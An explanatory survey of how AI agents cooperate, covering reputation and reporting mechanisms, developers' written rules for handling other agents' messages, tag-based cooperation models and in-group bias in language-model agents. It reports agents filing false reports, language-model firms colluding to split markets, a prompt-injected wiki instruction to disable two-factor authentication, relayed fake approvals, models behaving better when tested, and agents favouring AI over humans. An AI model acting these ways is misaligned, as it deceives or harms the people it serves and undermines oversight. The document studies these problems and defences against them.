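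The escalation eventually hurts honest agents too. A reporter that is right 90% of the time has a score of 2/3 after 20 reports, but only 0.36 after 100, because its ten mistakes add 165 to the denominator. RepVote would give it 0.89 after the same 100 reports. This hardly matters in a 15-round simulation, but a platform that ran for years would probably need to let old mistakes expire.

The score also measures only an agent's reporting. An agent that deceives customers but accurately reports its rivals will have an excellent score, and the platform will remove it only if someone else reports it.

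### Error rates

The aim is to remove many of the agents that break a platform's norms and few of those that comply. Removing a compliant agent is a false rejection, and leaving a violator in place is a false acceptance. The best mechanism removed compliant agents at half the rate of the Naive mechanism when both caught the same share of violators.

Ye and Steinhardt compared whole runs by plotting detections against wrongful removals and dividing the area under the curve by the area that random removals would give. A result of 1 is no better than chance. The table shows their results for the finetuned bad agents and for those explicitly told to abuse reports.

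| | Marketing, finetuned | Chatbots, finetuned | Fishery, finetuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

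Backfire does very well against agents that lie constantly, because it removes them for lying. With finetuned chatbots it is worse than chance, because it removes too many good agents when their reports are rejected. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and kind of bad agent, and it usually needed less work from the verifier than Checked did. EscRepVote would be safer for an operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect, though an operator facing many obvious lies might prefer Backfire.

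As with the badge, the share of bad agents in the population matters, and here it was half. If only 5% of 1,000 agents were bad, a mechanism that removes 60% of bad agents and 10% of good ones would remove 30 bad agents and 95 good ones.

Language models play the customers in the simulations, and they may fall for different advertisements than people would. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, classified which agents had actually broken the norms. It missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a stronger model found, so some of the removals counted as wrongful may have been correct.

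The norms were also short, fixed and known to everyone, which made violations easier to define than they would be among agents with different owners and rules. But a chatbot could still break the accuracy norm just by making mistakes. And because the verifier reads the reporter's reason, a dishonest reporter might learn to persuade it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that an adversary could target the verifier, but they did not test this.

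### Reputation without a referee

In RepVote and EscRepVote, software keeps the scores and applies them. In CoopEval, agents instead looked at each other's records and decided for themselves whom to cooperate with. This form of reputation did much worse than contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues showed each agent what its new partner had done in the last three rounds. In a second version, the agent also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done, and so on. With this additional history, the models achieved 23% of the possible gain from cooperation, down from 32%, even though the history lets an agent distinguish a partner that exploited a cooperator from one that was punishing a defector. The records were accurate, so false reports can't explain the poor result.

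The models punished defection much more reliably than they rewarded cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Some of this difference may reflect cooperation breaking down over time, since partners lacked a record only in the first round. An agent has little reason to build a good record if other agents don't treat it better as a result.

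In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the agents may have lacked a shared norm for interpreting the records. He also cautions that CoopEval tested particular versions of each mechanism, so another version of the reputation mechanism might do better.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found one that did. In its main game, an agent can accept a loss to give its partner a larger benefit, and no pair meets twice. The recipient then tells everyone how the donor behaved, in one of five tones that include praise and criticism. Without these messages, six of the eight models never cooperated. With them, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 without telling the agents what the numbers meant, which fits Tewolde's explanation.

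Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. The ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped cooperating with agents that kept defecting. Checking gossip this way is easier in a small group than on a large platform, where an agent may have no experience of the partner it has to judge.

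Contracts and mediators don't require agents to interpret records. In CoopEval's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Suppose a mediator publishes a rule that it will cooperate on behalf of both agents if both hand over their decisions, and defect on behalf of an agent that does so alone. If the partner uses the mediator, an agent earns 2 by using it too and 1 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent earns 1 either way. A selfish agent therefore loses nothing by using the mediator, provided it trusts the mediator to follow the rule.

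In CoopEval, some weaker models did not consistently accept this offer, which helps explain why contracts performed better. But both approaches need a third party that every agent accepts, and contracts also need a way to enforce payment. Where agents from different organisations have neither, reports and reputation may be the best option.

### Violations that nobody reports

Reports from other agents depend on rivalry. If two petrol stations' pricing agents both profit from high prices, neither has a reason to report the other, and the drivers who pay those prices can't report them because they aren't on the platform. Better reliability scores don't help in this case because there are no reports.

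*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement that doesn't rely on the agents' cooperation. In its simulated markets, two firms run by language models decide how much of several goods to sell, and can raise their profits by dividing the market between them. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. When separate software monitored public market results and imposed penalties, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%.

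The evidence came from the market, so a competitor couldn't distort it with a false accusation. But this only works for harm that appears in data the operator can see. It might catch two sellers dividing a market, but it would probably miss a false claim in an advertisement.

### Returning under a new name

Ye and Steinhardt gave each agent one identity, and agents removed by the platform stayed out. On an open platform, the owner of a removed agent might register it again. Under EscRepVote, an agent with three false reports needs 36 true ones to get back to a score of 2/3, which is where a new account starts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this whitewashing and points out that when new identities are easy to get, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. Lowering the starting score wouldn't fully solve the problem,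 because one owner could open many accounts and have them all report the same rival.

ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a public registry where AI agents can record identities and ratings on a blockchain. It forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes. Creating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

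The registry's averages are also easy to distort because ratings have almost no upper or lower limit. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

One remedy is to make identities hard to replace, for example by tying each agent to a responsible person, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Another is to count only evidence that is expensive to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates service providers by tracing payments from the network a buyer already trusts, so an account that has only traded with its owner's other accounts gains little. In simulated attacks, manipulating these ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard rating method. However,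 an honest newcomer that nobody in the network has paid yet has as much trouble getting a good rating as a fake account does.

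## Developers' written rules for dealing with other agents

An agent that receives a message from a stranger with no reliable record still has to decide what to do. The developer shapes much of that decision by writing down how its models should behave and training them to match. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the intended behavior of its Claude models, and OpenAI's Model Spec does the same for the GPT models.

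On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec, organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The detailed rules discussed below come from an earlier edition, *Model Spec* (2025). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text and the old "philosophically and practically similar", so the older rules are probably still a good guide to what OpenAI wants, though the wording may have changed. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

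### Whose instructions count

Anthropic uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should act on, which are Anthropic itself, operators (businesses and individuals that build products with Claude) and users. Claude usually trusts them in that order, although users have some entitlements that operators can't override. Any other party, such as an agent negotiating for another person, is a non-principal. Claude should treat instructions from a non-principal agent, an e-mail or a search result as information about what someone wants.

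OpenAI ranks instructions by where they appear. Its own fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then developer messages, then user messages. Text returned by a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. If another agent's message arrives as tool output, the model can use it as information but doesn't have to obey it.

An AI can still be a principal. When one Claude instance (the orchestrator) divides a job among others (subagents), it acts as their operator or user, so they should generally follow its instructions. The orchestrator treats what they send back only as information. Two Claude instances negotiating for different people are non-principals to each other. Anthropic thus bases trust on an agent's role, and a copy of Claude gets no extra authority for being a copy. OpenAI gives no authority even to the model's own earlier messages.

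OpenAI also requires an agent that delegates work to make sure its subagents stay within the same permissions and obey any later order to stop. Without this rule, an agent could get around a spending limit by asking a subagent to pay.

These rules depend on the model correctly identifying where a message came from. In OpenAI's format, the user's slot in a conversation is also a catch-all for other data. A developer who pastes another agent's messages there without marking them as quotations may accidentally give that agent the user's authority. OpenAI asks the model to identify which text is really quoted, but warns that this can be extremely difficult.

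### Good faith toward other agents

An agent can be a friend and still have no authority. A colleague's agent may be honest and want the same outcome, but someone may have deceived it, or it may have misunderstood its instructions. Errors also accumulate as agents pass messages along. If each agent relays a message correctly 95% of the time, a message relayed through five agents is correct only about 77% of the time.

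Anthropic asks Claude to be courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous too, and lets it be suspicious of agents that are adversarial or show ill intent. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, adds that Claude should "basically never" lie to anyone it deals with, though it may withhold information. A Claude agent booking freight may therefore refuse to reveal its budget, but it shouldn't invent a cheaper quote from a rival haulier.

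OpenAI puts more weight on caution. Before using a tool, the model should consider whether the other party is trustworthy and whether it is asking for more information than the task needs. OpenAI lists deception among the high-risk activities that an agent must avoid unless its instructions explicitly authorise them. That clause alone would let an owner authorise a bluff about a rival quote, though other rules in the document might still forbid it.

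### A relayed approval

Suppose a company uses one agent to book freight and another to manage storage. The freight agent has access to the delivery records. The storage agent tells it that the operations manager has approved deleting last year's records, and asks it to delete them. Deleting records isn't part of booking freight, and nobody can undo the deletion.

Under Anthropic's rules, the storage agent is a non-principal, so its request is not an order. The reported approval is evidence that the manager wants the records deleted, and Claude has to judge how good that evidence is. In the closest guidance, the constitution says Claude should give unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator or Anthropic no more than a user's level of trust. By the same reasoning, an unverified claim from the storage agent shouldn't carry the manager's authority. The constitution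 also says Claude should avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks for them. Together these passages suggest that Claude should check with the manager, but they don't say so explicitly.

OpenAI says more explicitly that an agent must stay within its agreed scope, meaning the permitted tasks, costs and side effects, unless the original user or developer approves a change. The agent must do this even if the extra action seems to be in the user's interest. The freight agent should therefore leave the records alone and ask. If someone else set the task, even a genuine approval from the operations manager may not be enough, unless that person has given the manager the power to approve changes.

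In a similar example from OpenAI, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask for confirmation, even though the user told it to follow the page.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's October 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Storage agent's request | Information | No authority unless someone has delegated it |
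| Reported approval | Evidence to weigh | Not enough to change the scope |
| Expected response | Caution, probably a question to a principal | Notify the original user or developer and ask |
| Left to the model | How far to believe the report and whether to check it | What the scope covers and whether someone has delegated authority |

An agent can decide whether to ask by comparing the average costs of asking, deleting and refusing. Suppose deleting the records without approval would cost the company 100, ignoring a genuine approval would cost 5, and asking the manager would cost 1. If the approval is genuine with probability *p*, deleting costs 100(1 − *p*) on average and refusing costs 5*p*. Asking therefore costs least when *p* is between 20% and 99%.

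Now suppose the storage agent asks the freight agent to move the records to an archive, where the loss from a mistake would be only 4. Going ahead is then better than asking if *p* is above 75%. An agent that is 90% sure should ask before deleting the records but can archive them immediately. On a strict reading, OpenAI's scope rule requires the agent to ask in both cases. Anthropic's rules leave more room to archive the records without asking, although in one of its examples Claude points out extra bugs in a program without necessarily fixing them.

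Anthropic also says Claude can be less wary of unverified instructions that ask it to be more cautious. If the same logic applies to agents, the freight agent should more readily believe a report that the manager has withdrawn permission than a report that the manager has granted it. This is sensible when stopping does little harm, but a rival's agent could exploit it to halt a shipment by falsely reporting that the shipment's owner had cancelled it.

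### Refusing, stopping and reporting

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to refuse openly when it won't do a task, rather than do it badly while pretending to try. If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to pause, it should comply and express any disagreement in words, because stopping is rarely harmful. It shouldn't undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident that it is right. Claude therefore shouldn't evade a shutdown because another agent has given it a persuasive argument for doing so.

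OpenAI requires each scope to include a time limit, after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. The October 2026 edition adds a section on human oversight. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes it, a model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown.

OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid a model to appoint itself an enforcer of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. If the freight agent suspects that an attacker controls the storage agent, it can warn its user but shouldn't contact the police on its own initiative. It could still report other agents to a platform if instructed to. Anthropic's passage on other agents allows suspicion but doesn't specify whom to tell.

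### Properties that cause good outcomes

A developer also needs to know which properties affect how safely an agent interacts with others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes that researchers study these properties one at a time, testing how each affects the outcome when agents interact and separately measuring how strongly a given agent has it. The properties include altruism, spite, keeping commitments even when that is to the agent's disadvantage, skill at judging whether others are trustworthy, and impartiality, which would cover whether an agent favours its own copies for no good reason.

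An agent can score well on one test without being able to tell true reports from false ones. If a test consists of 100 false reports of a manager's approval, an agent that ignores every message from other agents scores 100%, because every report is false. An agent that checks each report and reaches the right answer 98% of the time scores 98%. But in a company where 90 of every 100 reported approvals are genuine, the first agent handles only 10 correctly, while the second still handles 98.

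To show that a property causes an outcome, researchers have to change the property and hold everything else fixed. They could run the same agents on the same tasks with and without training in checking approvals, then count the unauthorised actions and needless delays. Any improvement is more likely to carry over to new tasks and partners if it appears across several different ones. Simply comparing models gives weaker evidence, because newer models might be both more polite and better at checking, and politeness would then be correlated with safer behaviour without causing it.

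The foundation's own example is the GovSim fishery, where researchers added one sentence about overfishing and left the rest of the game unchanged.

The foundation gives several reasons to distrust scores from familiar games. The games are simple, models have probably read about them in training, and small changes in wording can change how a model plays. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The foundation adds that language models aren't very strategic and may cooperate out of incompetence, but this is less convincing now that newer models have consistently defected in CoopEval's single-round games.

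The proposed properties overlap, and a poor definition of one could undermine the research built on it. The foundation also does not claim that each property is desirable. Skill at judging trustworthiness, like a reliable badge, could help a cartel. The foundation would therefore keep simulations, but use them to check predictions about agents whose properties researchers have already measured.

### Tests of the written rules

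OpenAI released 596 prompts in March 2026 to test whether models follow the Model Spec. They cover 225 specific points, and each comes with a short description of what compliance means. Each prompt is a short conversation, which may include messages from tools. They can test whether a model obeys an instruction hidden in a tool's output, but not what happens when five agents work together for a week and one gradually persuades the others that a limit no longer applies.

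*Agents of Chaos* studies a setting closer to that one, with agents built using OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model lasting memory, tools and messaging channels. The paper warns that small conceptual mistakes can lead to irreversible actions in these systems, even if the underlying model does well on isolated tasks.

In *Institutional AI*, banning collusion had a weak effect, which is another reason for caution. But the ban appeared only in a prompt, and extensive training on a rule may work better.

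### Fixed prohibitions and case-by-case judgement

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they acknowledge that clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to spot.

Resistance to manipulation matters most in systems with many agents, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model is fooled by one in every 1,000 deceptive messages, an attacker who sends 1,000 different ones has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker can also reuse a successful message on other instances of the same model, which will often respond in the same way. An attacker can't persuade a model to delete records on a relayed approval if the model follows a rule never to do so.

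The best argument for judgement is that rules written in advance will sometimes require the wrong action. If the storage agent warns that a shipment is about to go to the wrong address and nobody is available to approve a change, an agent that sticks to its scope may let the shipment leave. Constant questions also weaken the human check they are meant to provide. OpenAI itself warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything.

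OpenAI has had to allow for judgement in its rules. Its *Model Release Notes* record that it added the scope rule in September 2025 and clarified a month later that models may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority when this fits what the user wants. For example, a coding agent should normally follow the instructions in a project's documentation.

Askell and Carlsmith also worry about how rules generalise. Training Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't benefit the person, might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about helping. An agent trained to reject all messages from other agents might likewise become uncooperative in settings where trust is appropriate.

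They think rules make most sense when errors are severe, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. A relayed approval for an irreversible action meets all three conditions, so it seems right to have a fixed rule that the agent must confirm the approval with someone who has the authority to give it. Judgement is better for minor, reversible actions, because mistakes do little harm and requests for confirmation take up people's attention.

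Either approach can fail if it exists only in training, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Software outside the model can enforce some limits. OpenAI recommends keeping a structured record of an agent's permitted tools, maximum cost and deadline. A payment system that reads this record can reject a transfer above the limit, even if a convincing message led the agent to attempt it.

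## Recognition by tags and group labels

An agent often has to deal with a stranger before anyone can check the stranger's record or authority. It may see only a name, or a line in its prompt that gives the stranger's team or model family. In the badge example, a tag like this was useful only while few foes copied it. Biologists and economists have studied what happens when friends can adopt new tags and foes can copy them.

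### Helping agents with similar tags

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents that have no memory and hear no gossip. Each agent has a tag *t*, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance *T*. When agent A gets a chance to help agent B, it does so if

|t<sub>A</sub> − t<sub>B</sub>| ≤ T<sub>A</sub>

Helping lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 1. In each generation, every agent gets three chances to help an agent picked at random. The program then compares each agent's score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer leaves an offspring with the same tag and tolerance. One offspring in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly different tolerance.

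An agent that helps can expect nothing in return, because it will probably never meet the same agent again and no other agent learns that it helped. Agents still helped in an average of 73.6% of encounters across 30 runs of 30,000 generations each.

The runs begin with random tags and tolerances. Two random tags differ by 1/3 on average, so a random tolerance is large enough for an agent to help in about 67% of encounters at first. Tolerant agents then become rarer, because less tolerant ones receive just as much help and give less. In one typical run, the helping rate had fallen to 43% by generation 70. But the members of a few small groups happened to have similar tags and low tolerances. They helped each other and multiplied, until one group made up 75% to 80% of the population.

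No group stays dominant permanently. Suppose all members of the dominant group have a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.03, and a mutation produces an agent with a tag of 0.52 and a tolerance of 0.01. The members help the mutant but it doesn't help them, because the difference of 0.02 between their tags is within their tolerance but exceeds the mutant's. Ignoring agents outside the group, a member receives 3 on average per generation and loses 0.3 by helping, which leaves 2.7, while the mutant keeps the full 3. The mutant's descendants help each other and keep receiving help from the old group, which dies out. The donation rate dips during the takeover and then recovers.

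A new group starts strict, with an average tolerance of 0.010. Being strict gains its members little while there are no similar outsiders to exploit the group. Random mutations then push the average up, because tolerance can't fall below zero. By the end, average tolerance has reached 0.027 and the group is vulnerable to the next invader.

Cooperation also depends heavily on how often agents meet and what helping costs.

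| Chances to help per generation | Cost of helping | Donation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 73.6% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 79.2% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 60.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.7% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.2% |

These thresholds depend on how agents learn. When an agent copied a more successful one with a probability that grew with the difference in their scores, one chance to help per generation was enough for a donation rate of 49%.

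### Agents that could not refuse

In 2002 the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt pointed out that under this rule agents with identical tags must help each other, because the distance between their tags is 0 and tolerance cannot be lower than 0. Riolo and colleagues had found that about 97% of an established group had exactly the same tag, so most of the cooperation was compulsory.

Roberts and Sherratt reran the simulation with tolerances that could fall just below zero. A tolerance below zero makes an agent refuse to help every other agent. The donation rate dropped from 73.6% to 1.5%, because an agent could now inherit the group's tag and accept help without giving any.

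Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reproduced this result, but replied that mutation in the new version produced too many agents that never help. When they made such mutations less common, cooperation returned, though how much depended on the costs, the number of encounters and the way agents learned. They agreed that defectors can invade any one group, but argued that cooperation can survive in the whole population because a group with more reliable members replaces the one that collapses. They gave no donation rates for these versions, so it is hard to judge how much cooperation survived.

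Later work mostly supports the objection. *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) found that tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation unless agents start with a bias toward helping similar others. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008) notes that earlier tag models rarely produced cooperation when any agent could meet any other, which suggested that cooperation requires agents to interact mainly with neighbours.

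Sigmund's *Sympathy and similarity* describes an exception, a model without neighbours in which cooperators can outnumber defectors if the benefit of helping is slightly more than twice its cost. This threshold applies under the most favourable conditions, when tags mutate often and behaviour rarely. Cooperators can then presumably move to a new tag before defectors catch up, much as the planned Mark XV would have changed its codes before an enemy could reuse them.

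### The secret handshake

A new tag can also start cooperation in a population where no one cooperates. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a mutant that sends a signal and changes its behaviour when its opponent sends the same one. Economists call this a secret handshake.

Suppose everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects and earns 1. A few agents appear that send a new signal, cooperate with anyone who sends it, and defect against the rest. With the payoffs used earlier, they earn 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else. If they make up a share *s* of the population, they average 1 + 2*s* while the ordinary defectors still earn 1, so their strategy spreads.

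Now suppose a mimic appears that sends the signal but defects anyway. It earns 5 from each agent that trusts the signal, so mimics displace handshakers just as selfish agents displaced altruists. The signal becomes useless and everyone earns 1 again. Robson concluded that a signal can bring cooperation to the single-round game temporarily but not permanently.

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) found in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* that a different handshake can then invade the defectors, so the population alternates between cooperation and defection. They calculated that as mutations become extremely rare, agents cooperate half the time on average. In the published version, they say only that agents cooperate "a positive fraction of the time". Cooperation is generally more common when its payoff is much higher than that of mutual defection and the gain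 from exploiting a cooperator is small.

Sending the signal also reduces the sender's payoff. If the reduction is *k*, handshakers average 1 + 2*s* − *k*, so they do better than ordinary defectors only when *s* is above *k*/2. With a *k* of 0.1, the signal could spread only if more than 5% of the population already used it.

When agents are tempted to defect, a handshake works only until mimics copy it, but mimics have no such advantage in the stag hunt. If everyone stays out and earns 2, agents with a handshake can hunt together for 4 and still earn 2 with everyone else. A mimic that sends the signal and then stays out also earns 2, which is less than the agents it imitates. The signal therefore remains reliable, and the whole population can switch permanently to hunting.

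Some biological tags are hard to fake because the trait that marks an organism also makes it help others with the same mark. Biologists use the term "green beard", from an imaginary example by Richard Dawkins, for a gene that produces a mark, recognition of that mark and help for its bearers. Sigmund describes a real one in the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. Its cells carry a protein that sticks to the same protein on other cells, so a cell can hardly carry the tag without sticking to others that have it. When conditions are harsh, the cells join into a stalk that disperses their spores.

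A name or team in a prompt has no such link to behaviour, and software can copy it instantly. (Evidence that two agents actually decide alike is a different kind of signal, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) argues.)

### Language models in arbitrary groups

People tend to favour their own group even when the grouping is meaningless. The psychologist Henri Tajfel showed this in 1970 by putting people into arbitrary groups and asking them to divide rewards between others. Researchers have since found the same pattern in language models.

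Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, investigated the source of this favouritism in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Chen placed eight agents at a time in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and its log recorded what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions, with or without the log and the labels. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's candidate minus the points it gave to the outsider.

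In earlier studies, the agent dividing the points got nothing, no matter how it divided them. Chen added a version in which the agent could keep some of the points.

| Model | Effect of label alone, nothing to keep | Effect of label alone, can keep points | Added by history, can keep points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
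| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When GPT-5.6 Terra agents divided points they could not keep, they gave nearly everything to their own group because of the label alone. When they could keep points, the label mattered much less, and most of the favouritism came from the ten rounds of history. The wording of the task in which they could not keep points also seems to encourage favouritism. Deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing divisions from more than half to a quarter.

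Some of the shift occurred because most models kept fewer points when they had a history, which left more to divide unequally. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, and an agent that keeps 7 can favour its group by at most 3. With a history, most models kept less than 3.

Refusals can also distort this kind of experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 23.8% of trials in one condition. When the prompt gave it a personality, whether agreeable or disagreeable, it refused about 2% of the time. Averaging only the completed trials may therefore leave out a large and unrepresentative share of the model's responses.

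### Copying the group's behaviour

To find out why history matters, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. In some, each group had favoured itself. In others, everyone had split the points evenly. In others still, the agent's own group had favoured the other group. In a final script, each group had favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy toward the agent and the outsider had been generous. The table shows the favouritism under each script when agents could keep points.

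| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents copy the behaviour they have observed and use the label to extend it to strangers. Neither a fixed loyalty to the label nor the number of points kept can explain the reversal.

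Testing an agent among others running the same model can mislead. GPT-6 Astra agents split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions during ordinary play, so they saw almost nothing but even splits. When given a log in which groups favoured their own members, they favoured their own group too. Claude Opus 5.5 agents copied generosity toward outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

An individual's record can outweigh its group label. Given a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Most of the stronger models also gave an established member of their group about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. A foe that copies the group's label would therefore gain little from these models when they can give to an established member instead.

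Chen then scripted a betrayal, in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave much less to uninvolved members of its group, and mostly kept the points rather than giving them to the other group. A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group repaired this best. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism was 9.3 with a reprimand, 6.9 if the offenders returned the points, 6.1 if they apologised and 2.3 if nobody did anything. This fits the idea that agents copy the group's norm, since a reprimand shows what the group will accept.

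Attacks by the other group had no consistent effect. GPT-4o agents favoured their own group more afterwards, and GPT-5.1 agents favoured it less.

The exact effect sizes are uncertain. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose eliminated the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted in the nine stronger OpenAI models under every wording Chen tried.

### Model families as factions

In a real system, the label is more likely to be a model's name than Circle or Square. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether it matters if agents know each other's model family. They put 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five open-weight families, such as Gemma and Qwen, into two voting games. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others.

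In Leader Election, the agents have 20 rounds to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, they remove one agent at a time by a two-thirds majority until only a few remain. All the agents succeed or fail together, and none gains by winning an election or loses by leaving the game.

The researchers looked for blocs of agents that voted alike and scored how closely these blocs matched the labels. A score of 0 is the match expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the range of scores across group sizes.

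| What the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

When the names were shuffled, the blocs matched the false names much more closely than the real families. Shuffled colours had a similar effect. In Exclusion games with 12 agents, the blocs matched the colours with scores of 0.72 and 0.75 and the real families with scores of about 0. Similar writing styles or a model's reputation therefore can't explain most of the effect.

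On average, groups with visible names needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The largest drop was in Exclusion with 12 agents, where success was 39% less likely than without names. When the elected leader also had to answer a difficult science question on the group's behalf, groups with visible names gave about 10% fewer correct answers.

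The voting rule may explain this. A leader needs seven of the nine agents' votes, so a family of three can't elect one alone. If each family starts by backing one of its own members, the group wastes rounds before anyone switches to another candidate.

These results fit with Chen's experiments, in which a bare label had its largest effect when the agent had nothing to lose. Individual agents have nothing to lose in these games either, but the group does, so a bias that doesn't harm the individual can still harm the group. Blocs may also reinforce themselves if agents see others voting by family and copy them, though Del Giudice and colleagues did not test this explanation. Voting together does not prove hostility, because the agents may just be using the label as a convenient way to choose whom to support.

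### Humans as the other group

An agent that favours its own group could treat all AI agents as its group and humans as outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* with 64 instances of GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. An agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others and received none itself.

In one version, the middle option gave both recipients 12 points. Agents chose close to the middle when both recipients belonged to the same group. When one recipient came from each group, agents chose option 4 on average, which gave 15 points to the member of their own group and 9 to the outsider.

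In another version, the middle option gave both recipients 0, and each further gain for one took about twice as much from the other. Agents' choices still fell between option 5, which gives 4 to the insider and −5 to the outsider, and option 4, which gives 6 and −9. They lowered the combined total to put their own group ahead, although they received no payoff for doing so.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told agents that the other group was entirely human, and returned when they led the agents to believe that these humans were probably simulated. In the version with 12 points each, the average choice fell from 6.7 to between 2.9 and 6.4, depending on how they planted the belief. A filter that kept unverified claims about who was human out of the agents' stored notes brought the choices back to the middle.

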